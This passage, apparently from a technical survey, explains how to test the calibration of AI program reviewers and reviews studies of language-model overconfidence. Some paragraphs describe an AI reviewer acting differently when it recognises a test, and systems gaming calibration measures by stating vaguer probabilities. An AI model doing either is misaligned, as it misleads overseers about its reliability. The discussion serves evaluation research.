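The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however badly, leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues put no limit on how long the reasoner may take to learn a pattern, and they describe their algorithm as impractical, with poor bounds on its speed. Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses no information about programs, but a company can calculate how many forecasts it needs before the average error is small. With a logical inductor, the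 company could not tell whether the prices have become reliable yet.

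## Checking claimed probabilities against what happens

A company can test whether its program reviewer is calibrated by running programs and comparing the outcomes with the reviewer's claimed probabilities. To test calibration on each input, the company runs the same program many times. It can test calibration on average by running many different programs once each.

### One program, many runs

The formal definition of a calibration-safe system compares p, how often the system replies "halts" when asked about a program, with h, how often the program halts. A tester can estimate p by asking the system the same question many times, and h by running the program many times with fresh random choices.

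Li and colleagues' formula ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs. For an estimate within 0.05 of the truth at 95% confidence, the formula gives 738, so the tester needs about 740 queries and 740 runs. Applying the inequality directly to the gap between p and h shows that, with 740 of each, the estimated gap is within 0.071 of the true gap at the same confidence.

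Suppose the system replies "halts" to 592 of the 740 queries (80%) and the program halts in 444 of the 740 runs (60%). The estimated gap of 20 percentage points is within the tolerance of 25, but the true gap could be from about 13 to 27. If 2,300 queries and 2,300 runs show the same gap, the margin falls to 4 points and the system passes on the "halts" clause. The tester can use the same queries to measure how often the system replies "does not halt", which is needed for the other clause.

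These figures assume independent draws. If the system stores its first reply and repeats it, 740 queries yield only one draw. The checklist for probability claims in *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) therefore includes what counts as a repetition, along with the event, the information behind the claim, and the conditions that would make the claim invalid.

An event that never occurs in the test may still be possible. If it has probability q in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n. After 740 runs in which a program never wipes the database, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it does so in at most 0.4% of runs. A program at that limit, running once a day, would have a 77% chance of wiping the database within a year. To show with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 21,300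 runs without a loss.

The same bound causes a problem for abstention. Suppose a program always halts and the system answers "don't know" to all 740 queries. If p is exactly 0, the system complies, because the clause about "halts" does not apply. If p is 0.1%, the gap between p and h is 99.9 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 25, but the system would still abstain on all 740 queries nearly half the time. Further queries lower the bound on p but never show that p is 0.

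*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) calls a hypothesis verifiable in chance if, for any chosen limit on the chance of error, some method stays within the limit and becomes ever more likely, with more data, to accept the hypothesis when it is true. "This system sometimes replies 'halts'" is verifiable because one such reply proves it. No method can verify "This system never replies 'halts'" in this sense, because any method that usually accepted it after n queries would also usually accept it for a system with a small enough nonzero probability p of replying "halts".

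### What a time limit changes

A tester can observe that a program has halted, but can't observe that it never will. Suppose 444 of 740 runs halt within an hour and the tester then ends the other 296. At 95% confidence, at least 55% of runs halt, but the true figure could be 100%, because the unfinished runs might have halted later.

The test can therefore show that a claimed chance of halting is too low, but not that it is too high. If the system replies "halts" 20% of the time, the gap is clearly more than 25 points and the system fails. If it replies "halts" every time, no test result can refute it.

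The tester can remove the uncertainty by asking whether the program halts within an hour, but this is a different question from whether it ever halts. If a program halts within an hour in 20% of runs and after a year in the rest, the correct probability is 20% for the first question and 100% for the second. The answer to the first can also depend on the machine's speed, so a limit on the number of steps is more precise than a limit in hours.

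The time limit also helps with self-referential programs. A program with one hour can run the system only a limited number of times, so if it learns about p only by sampling the system's replies, some frequency of answering "halts" is exactly calibrated.

### Many claims at once

When a system states its probabilities as numbers, testers usually start with a reliability diagram. They group claims with similar probabilities into bins, then plot the share of claims in each bin that came true against the bin's average claimed probability. This is Dawid's calibration curve drawn from a finite sample.

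The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N claims, with an average claim of c_b and a share o_b that came true, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - c_b|.$$

The invented results below cover 1,000 programs. For each one, the system stated the probability that the program would delete no files in its first hour.

| Claim | Number of programs | Share that deleted no file | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
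|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| 30% | 100 | 38% | 8 points | 0.8 |
| 50% | 200 | 52% | 2 points | 0.4 |
| 70% | 200 | 64% | 6 points | 1.2 |
| 95% | 400 | 85% | 10 points | 4.0 |

The ECE is 6.8 percentage points. Most of it comes from the 95% claims, which a company would be most likely to act on. The company would expect 20 of those 400 programs to delete a file, but 60 did.

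The ECE ignores how well the claims separate safe programs from unsafe ones. The Brier score, the average squared gap between claim and outcome, takes account of both. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each claimed probability and the share of those claims that came true, which is 0.0056 in the table. Resolution measures how far those shares differ from the overall rate of 62.4%, and is 0.0520. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall rate, which is 0.624 × 0.376 = 0.2346. The system's Brier score is the calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.1882. Correcting the claimed probabilities to match the observed shares would lower the score by only 0.0056, so most of the remaining error comes from missing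 information about the programs.

The Brier score is a poor guide to rare harms. If a program wipes the database in 1% of runs and the system puts the chance at 0.01%, its expected score is worse by about 0.0001. That is the same penalty as for stating 51% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. It penalises the first error about 180 times as heavily as the second, and the penalty is infinite if the system states 0% for something that then occurs.

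### How bins distort the error

Real systems may state hundreds of different probabilities, so the tester has to choose how to group them into bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a system states an 82% probability that each of 100 programs will not delete a file, and a 98% probability for each of another 100. None of the first group deletes a file, but 20 of the second group do. A single bin from 80% to 100% shows zero error, because the average claim is 90% and 90% of the 200 programs delete nothing. With a separate bin for each group, the error is 18 points in both.

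Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because random variation makes even a perfect system look bad. The next table is for a system that states the correct probability for each of 1,000 programs. The probabilities are all very close to 50% and differ only in later decimal places.

| Number of bins | Programs in each bin | Expected ECE of the perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
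| 10 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 12.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 points |

Two published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the testers used similar bins and similar numbers of claims.

The ECE can also jump when claims barely change. Suppose half the programs always delete a file, half never do, and the system gives each a 50% chance of deleting one. The ECE is zero. If the system lowers its claim to 49.9% for the programs that never do and raises it to 50.1% for the others, and 50% is the boundary between two bins, the ECE becomes 49.9 points.

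Smooth calibration error avoids this jump. It multiplies each error (outcome minus claim) by a weight w that depends on the claim, then averages the results. The smooth error is the largest average that any permitted w can produce. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two claims can differ by no more than the claims themselves. Between 49.9% and 50.1%, w can change by at most 0.002, so the positive errors at 49.9% and the negative ones at 50.1% almost cancel, leaving a smooth error of about 0.05 percentage points.

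Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran (2023), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, judged such measures by how well they track the true error, which they took to be the calibration distance averaged over the claims. In this example, that is 0.1 points. Smooth calibration error tracks this distance only loosely. Ignoring constant factors, a smooth error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1. They proved that no measure can do fundamentally better if the tester sees only the claims and outcomes, not the inputs.

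A system can also score better on some measures by hiding what it knows. Suppose it knows that 50 programs each have a 40% chance of deleting a file and another 50 each have a 60% chance. If it states those chances, random variation gives it an expected ECE of about 5.5 points. If it states 50% for all 100, the variation averages out over a larger group and the expected ECE falls to 3.9 points. The honest claims have the better expected Brier score, at 0.24 against 0.25.

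Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found this fault in all the existing calibration measures they examined for sequences of forecasts. They proposed a version of smooth calibration error, computed on random subsets of the forecasts, under which the expected error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, constructed a measure for batches of claims made together that honest forecasts minimise exactly. It averages the error over different ways of splitting the claims into two bins. These measures matter most when developers train or select systems by their calibration scores, because the systems may otherwise learn to give vaguer answers.

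### Counting abstentions

A system can look calibrated because it answers only easy questions. Suppose a company tests two reviewers on 600 short scripts and 400 complex programs, and 95% of the scripts and 70% of the programs delete no files. Both reviewers give each script a 95% chance of deleting no files. For each complex program, Reviewer A answers "don't know" and Reviewer B gives a 70% chance.

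Both have an ECE of zero on the claims they make. But A abstains on 120 of the 150 programs that delete a file. If the company runs programs even when A abstains, A's perfect calibration does nothing to prevent most of the losses.

Testers therefore need to report coverage, the share of questions the system answers, along with the error. A's coverage is 60% and B's is 100%. Coverage depends on the test set as much as on the system. If nine-tenths of the company's own programs are complex, A will answer only one question in ten.

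One way to combine the two figures is to treat each "don't know" as a claimed probability equal to the overall rate, here 85%. The Brier score is then 0.1215 for A and 0.1125 for B, against 0.1275 for a reviewer that abstains on everything, so A is only slightly better than no reviewer. This method suits a company that runs a program even when the reviewer abstains. If the company instead sends each of those programs to an engineer for $50, it should count that cost directly.

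Abstaining on uncertain cases also doesn't prevent confident errors, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out about AI judges. If a destructive script looks identical to a harmless one to reviewer A, it will give both a 95% probability of being harmless.

A test of the formal definition must include abstentions in the count, because Panigrahy and Sharan measure p over all replies. The tester must also decide whether a query that crashes or returns garbled text counts as an abstention, and this decision affects the result.

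### Why passing a test is not enough

No finite test can establish that a system meets a requirement covering every program. For any finite list of test programs, there is a system that answers correctly on all of them and replies "halts" about everything else. Its test results would match those of a calibration-safe system. A good average record is weaker evidence still, because a forecaster can achieve it without understanding programs at all.

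If a tester draws 3,000 programs at random from some source and finds no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 programs from that source would produce a violation. The test provides little evidence about programs written to defeat the system.

Each of those verdicts also has sampling error. If a tester checks 1,000 programs at 95% confidence each, up to 50 of the estimates may fall outside their margins. To be 95% confident that none do, the tester needs about 2,100 queries and 2,100 runs per program instead of 740 of each, or more than two million of each in total.

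Small audits can miss even common errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false. An auditor who checks 5 claims at random misses both errors 76% of the time. If half of all documents contain two such errors and the rest contain none, a document that passes the audit has only a 57% chance of having no errors, up from 50%. To catch at least one error 95% of the time, the auditor would have to check 31 of the 40 claims.

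A guarantee for every input needs a proof. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives the example of checking whether AB = C for matrices of 0s and 1s, with arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. A correct product always passes, and an incorrect one passes two independent tests at most a quarter of the time. This bound holds for every incorrect product, no matter how it was chosen, because the only randomness is in the checker's choice of v.

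*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* applies this idea to AI systems. A model has to prove to a fixed verification algorithm that each answer is correct, so the user doesn't need to rely on the model's average accuracy. A completed run proves that a deterministic program halts. But for any consistent set of axioms the verifier accepts, some programs run forever and can't be proved to do so from those axioms.

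More runs also can't correct for a system that behaves differently during tests. Suppose an AI reviewer calls a destructive program harmless in 5% of its replies during tests and 80% in deployment. A million test queries would estimate the 5% very precisely but would not reveal the 80%. Yoshua Bengio raises this concern in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* about AI systems that recognise tests and have a reason to behave well during them. He also objects that tests are spot checks, and proposes estimating an upper bound on the risk of each query or answer while the system is in use.

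A company can reduce the problem by auditing real replies. If it selects them at random after the system has answered, the system can't tailor its answers to the ones that will be audited. The system could still behave well while audits continue and change later. The reviewed program may also behave differently on a test machine, so the audit needs outcomes from conditions close to normal use.

### Claims whose outcomes nobody can observe

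Some claims never produce an outcome to compare with the claimed probability. A program may be too dangerous to run, or the claim may be that it runs forever. Conditional claims have the same problem when the condition is never met. For example, "If this program had access to the live database, it would wipe it with probability 2%" has no outcome if the company never grants access. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

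A tester can check whether a system's claimed probabilities agree with one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three such checks on language models. Two descriptions of the same event should receive the same probability. An event that includes another should be at least as probable as the one it includes. The probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 100%.

Suppose a system gives a 90% chance that a program halts and, when asked separately, a 75% chance that it runs forever. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 165%, so at least one must be wrong by 32.5 points or more. A tester can therefore show that the system violates a tolerance of 25 points without running the program.

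Language models can easily fail this check, because each question starts a separate conversation and nothing forces the answers to match. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) requires the answers to agree before interpreting them as states that do not depend on wording. Agreement is a weaker condition than full coherence, and it is different from calibration.

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers all such checks. Under the theorem, a forecaster's stated probabilities fit some valid probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at the stated probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies the theorem to AI models.

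*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the size of the failure. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges of values that don't overlap, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. That is 3.34 points more than the sum of the parts, 78.33%. If a full share pays $1 and is priced at the model's probability, a trader can buy a third of a share in each part, sell a third of a share in the whole, and make a certain profit of about 1.1 cents.

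Changing each claim by at most that profit is enough to make the claims coherent, and no smaller limit is enough. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's claims must be wrong by at least 1.1 points. The measure therefore gives a lower bound on the calibration error on each input, and adding questions can raise the bound but not lower it.

There is no corresponding upper bound. A reviewer that gives every program a 100% chance of halting and a 0% chance of running forever is coherent, even if many of them run forever. Conversely, good calibration results do not guarantee coherence. Freedman and Toni (2025) found that language models of the time gave incoherent probabilities for claims with indeterminate truth values, despite earlier work suggesting that such models could be well calibrated.

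Coherence can still give early evidence about accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measured how inconsistent forecasts on logically related questions were, before anyone knew the outcomes. These measures correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions with known outcomes, though more strongly for some checks than others. Making a forecaster more consistent on some checks did not reliably make it more consistent on others, so if a developer trains a system to pass a few checks, those checks lose much of their value as evidence.

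Exact agreement is too strict a standard for a forecaster whose claims contain some random error. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a statistical test that assumes the error's variance is proportional to T(1 − T), where T is the true probability. The typical error at 1% is then about a fifth of the error at 50%, so a three-point discrepancy between claims about a rare harm counts about five times as heavily as the same discrepancy between claims near 50%.

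### The cost of checking consistency

A predictor that answers questions about many combinations of events makes far more claims than anyone can compare. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), which the website Situational Intelligence listed in August, is about whether a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability queries are consistent, and whether anyone can verify this in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

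The paper connects this problem to proposals that derive safety from honest predictions of unwanted events. One such proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), uses a predictor that estimates the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given the available data and the predictor's initial assumptions. Even an exact posterior can be wrong if the data or assumptions are poor, but it is always coherent, so inconsistent answers would show that the predictor's estimates depart from it.

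Suppose a system predicts that 50% of programs that use the network delete a file, compared with 10% of other programs. The odds of a deletion are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so network use multiplies them by 9. The system also predicts that 60% of programs that delete a file use the network, compared with 20% of other programs. The odds of network use are 1.5 to 1 and 0.25 to 1, so a deletion multiplies them by 6. The two factors must be equal in any valid probability distribution, so the four percentages can't all be right. If the other three are unchanged, the 60% would have to be about 69%.

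Emerson (2026) studied this problem in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* for compact models that, like neural networks, can quickly calculate any one conditional probability. If no probability is zero, two sets of conditional claims are consistent exactly when every group of four such claims passes the test above. Comparing each pair of values with one fixed pair is enough, but with 100 yes-or-no features on each side, that still takes about 10⁶⁰ comparisons.

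Emerson proved that the problem is co-NP-complete. A tester can quickly confirm a violation once someone points it out, but no known method can always show quickly that there are no violations, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The proof turns a logical formula into two sets of conditional probabilities that conflict only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes it false. If the formula has 100 variables and only one assignment makes it false, a random group of four claims has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of revealing the conflict.

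Probabilities of zero make the problem even harder, because every group of four claims can pass while a longer chain fails. In an example Emerson takes from earlier work, two variables each have three possible values. Every group of four passes, but multiplying the probability ratios around a six-step loop gives 1/8, when the product must be 1 in a consistent model.

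## How well current AI systems predict themselves and other programs

Language models usually overestimate how often they will succeed. In tests published between December 2025 and October 2026, agents overestimated their success on programming tasks, in one case by 77 percentage points. The best models did much better at predicting whether other people's programs halt, and were right about 97% of the time. Most of these studies measure average calibration, discrimination or accuracy, and none applies Panigrahy and Sharan's per-input requirement. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

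### Forecasts before starting a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before making its forecast.

Every model in the study overestimated its success rate. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose. The study compares the average forecast with the actual success rate. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this comparison, so the full calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the two.

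Barkan and colleagues also measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Most models scored above 0.5, so their forecasts were too high but still somewhat informative about which attempts would succeed.

In a second experiment, researchers offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, so overconfidence would lose money. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before each new decision.

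Over 512 sequences of contract offers, GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models still predicted success more than half the time after repeatedly failing half their tasks.

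### Estimates during and after the work

An agent that has started a task has more information than one that has only read the description, but its estimates are not always better. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks, each requiring changes to several files in a real software project. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began, from the task and the existing code, or afterwards, from the proposed change. It could not run any tests.

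| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, chance could move a success rate by about nine points in either direction, far too little to explain the overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro was even more overconfident before the work began, when its estimates averaged 99%, or 77 points above its success rate. Measured by AUROC, all three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before seeing the finished work, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the agent saw a change that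 turned out to fail.

Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount whether the change worked or not. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 1 point, but it can't add information about which changes worked. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must be close to 35% for most tasks, which is little better than stating the base rate.

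Estimates made partway through the work show how an average can mislead. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the work to 37% after half and 17% after three-quarters, passing the true rate of 27%. But confidence fell slightly further on attempts that succeeded than on attempts that failed, so the drop gave no useful warning.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they questioned the working agent itself after each step of 499 software tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so they don't show whether agents generally gain or lose confidence as they work. In both studies, though, seeing more of the work often didn't improve discrimination.

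Results on research tasks were more encouraging, but only at the final step. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 646 questions that required web searches or expert knowledge, with eight attempts per question. The models stated their confidence at every step. Their confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60.

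The researchers attribute much of this to agents changing direction. One agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador searched first for ambassadors, then for schools with Nobel laureates, and finally for both together. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% was in searches it later abandoned. In one set of web-research questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Confidence became much more informative after the last change.

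The final estimates may have been more useful here than in Kaddour and colleagues' study because a research agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question. A programming agent that can't run the tests has less to check its answer against. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

### Confidence in exam answers

The models are also far too confident in their ordinary answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asks each model for an answer and a confidence level, then reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the expected calibration error but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more.

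The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. The last column below, calculated from those results, shows the confidence that would produce the same error if the model stated it for every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 points | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 points | 82% |
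| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 points | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 points | 91% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 points | 84% |

Accuracy in the table varies by a factor of ten, but the equivalent confidence stays between 82% and 97%. The more accurate models may therefore have lower errors mainly because they answer more questions correctly, not because they are less confident. The last column gives only an upper limit on average confidence, so it isn't enough to confirm this. In August 2025 the most accurate model on Scale AI's list had an accuracy of 25% and an error of 50 points. By May 2026 the most accurate model had nearly twice that accuracy and almost the same error.

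The exam exaggerates models' overconfidence because its organisers accepted exact-answer questions only if several leading models got them wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model claims 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. An exam made of those 10 questions would show 90% confidence and no correct answers. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used to select the questions. Comparisons over time also require the same questions, but a version released in September 2026 replaces some easy questions with harder ones, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

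### Predicting their own conduct

A forecast of success depends on the task's difficulty as well as on the model. Other studies test only whether a model can predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and co-authors trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about its own replies, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then compared these predictions with the actual replies.

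Binder and co-authors also trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, so they concluded that it had some information about itself that the records did not contain. The advantage appeared on simple questions but not on more complex questions.

Later research supports a limited form of this ability. Betley and co-authors (2025) trained models to have particular habits and found that the models could describe those habits without examples. Kaddour and colleagues also cite Lindsey (2026), who found limited but functional awareness of internal states.

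In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, a model's stated chance of success strongly predicted whether it would accept a contract. It chose roughly as a rational, somewhat risk-averse decision-maker with the same beliefs would. Its poor decisions came mostly from overestimating its chance of success.

A model can still misjudge how often it will do something. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, a model that expected its own replies to split evenly would have been wrong by 35 points. A model's accurate predictions of simple replies also do not show that it can give a calibrated probability of serious misconduct, such as deleting a database against instructions. Checking this calibration would require records of what the model did in many comparable situations.

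### Predicting whether programs halt

Predictions about other programs are more accurate, at least on established test sets. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tests models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools. About 66% halt on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. Each model could answer that a program halts, that it does not, or that the model did not know.

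GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong or "unknown" answer for about one program in forty. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 0.5% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 0.3%, compared with 26% for the older GPT-4o. Accuracy was lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several processes at once.

The competition's scoring makes a wrong answer very expensive. A correct "halts" earns 2 points, an incorrect one loses 32, and "unknown" scores 0. If q is the probability that the program halts, answering "halts" is worthwhile only when

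2q − 32(1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must exceed 32/34, or about 94%. A correct "does not halt" earns 1 point if the model also supplies a valid proof and nothing if the proof fails, while an incorrect one loses 16. The threshold is again about 94% for a model that is certain of its proof, and higher for any other.

Under a stricter procedure, the researchers sampled ten replies and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed. Disagreement between replies revealed some uncertainty that the models' single answers did not show. The procedure raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 225 to 2,895 by removing many heavily penalised errors. GPT-5 scored 3,520 with the same procedure, which would have placed second among the specialised tools in the competition.

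The researchers measured accuracy, proofs and abstention, but did not ask the models for probabilities. They did collect 20 replies per program, which can be used to estimate how often a model answers "halts" for that program. This is close to what the formal definition of calibration-safe requires. By the formula used earlier, 20 replies give an estimate within about 30 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a margin of 25 points would take 30 replies. A tester would still have to compare the frequency with the correct verdict separately for each program.

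GPT-5 was also much better at recognizing programs that could run forever than at proving that they could. When it correctly predicted that a program could run forever, an independent checker accepted its proof only 41% of the time. Most rejected proofs had the right format but described an invalid execution. A company could therefore not use the proofs to confirm most of these correct predictions.

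A separate test in *CWM* used Python translations of similar programs and also measured only accuracy. To show that a program could run forever, a model had to name an input that would make it do so. Both CWM and Qwen3 answered correctly about 94% of the time when allowed to reason first.

Kaddour and colleagues had models judge code written by other companies' models as well as their own, and found overconfidence in every combination. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher, but Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT's code higher, by 19 points. The earlier results therefore don't show that models understand other programs but not themselves. It may simply be harder to predict whether a change to a large software project will pass its tests than whether a competition program halts.

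### Questions that depend on the answer

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model on a program that calls that same model. The programs in the termination tests don't call a language model, so high scores on them are little evidence of how well a model would predict the self-referential programs in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof.

Researchers could easily run a basic test with the earlier example of a program that queries the model once and does the opposite of the reply. They would compare how often the model outputs "halts" with how often the program halts. A model could pass this test because a calibrated answer exists for that program.

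Agents already face a milder version of the problem when people act on their forecasts. Suppose a company stops any attempt that the agent gives less than a 50% chance of success. If an agent would have succeeded 40% of the time and forecasts 40%, the company stops every attempt and the agent never succeeds, so its forecast is 40 points too high. The same happens with any forecast below 50%, so the only calibrated forecast in that range is 0%.

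Restarting has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent finishes a task and correctly gives its answer a 30% chance of being right. The company discards the answer and tries again, and the new attempt has a 60% chance. The original forecast was right about the first attempt but 30 points too low for the task as a whole. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend such restarts because restarting worked better in their experiments than stepping in partway through.

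Studies can avoid these effects by letting every attempt finish and comparing the outcome with the agent's prediction. A company that intervenes needs a more precise prediction, such as "this attempt would succeed if allowed to continue", but it cannot check that prediction for the attempts it stops.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers train and rank models. Kalai and co-authors (2025) argue that guessing is the best policy when graders give credit only for correct answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. Under such grading, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "don't know" earns nothing.

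In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) examined the scoring of four widely used public benchmarks and found that none gives credit for abstaining, whereas a random guess on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average. He also cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and co-authors, which found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. That average comes from two pairs of models, so it may not hold for others.

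A penalty for wrong answers can correct the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises a model's expected score exactly when its probability of being right exceeds t. If t is 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The termination competition's penalties follow the same rule, with t at about 94%.

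Wu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, directly on this rule. They gave the model a different threshold for each question and penalised its errors accordingly. The method failed. The model abstained more often overall, but the threshold had little effect on its behaviour, and it abstained even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

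Wu and colleagues' second method worked better. The model gave an answer together with a confidence p, and the training averaged its reward over all possible thresholds. With a suitable scaling of the penalties, the reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The model gets the highest average reward, q², when its stated confidence p equals its chance q of being right. It can therefore increase its reward both by stating its confidence honestly and by answering more questions correctly. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 when it says 60%, but only 0.20 when it says 100%.

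The researchers trained the model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. They measured its discrimination and used a smoothed version of the expected calibration error to measure its calibration.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 63 points | 0.72 |
| Trained only for correct answers | 36% | 56 points | 0.79 |
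| Trained for correct answers and calibrated confidence | 40% | 18 points | 0.90 |
| GPT-5, without this training | 68% | 16 points | 0.71 |

The small model became about as well calibrated as GPT-5, though it solved far fewer problems. Its high AUROC shows that it had not simply lowered its confidence on every problem. On an easier set of competition problems from 2024, its error was only 3 points.

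The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. The trained model answered about 6% of them correctly, and its calibration error fell from 82 points before training to 46. With so few correct answers, almost all of the remaining error must be overconfidence. Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration as on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The comparison holds for Gemini, whose error was 45 points, but Grok's was 31 and GPT-5's was 10.

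Good calibration for whole answers did not guarantee good calibration for their parts. In one variant, the model gave a confidence for each step of a solution, and the reward depended on the product of these confidences. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, the product is 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even though 80% is too high for many of the steps. This variant had an error of 17 points for complete answers and 31 points for individual claims.

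An agent needs to forecast the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks described in text. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. Training then compared each forecast with the outcome of the attempt. The expected calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, with no loss in task performance.

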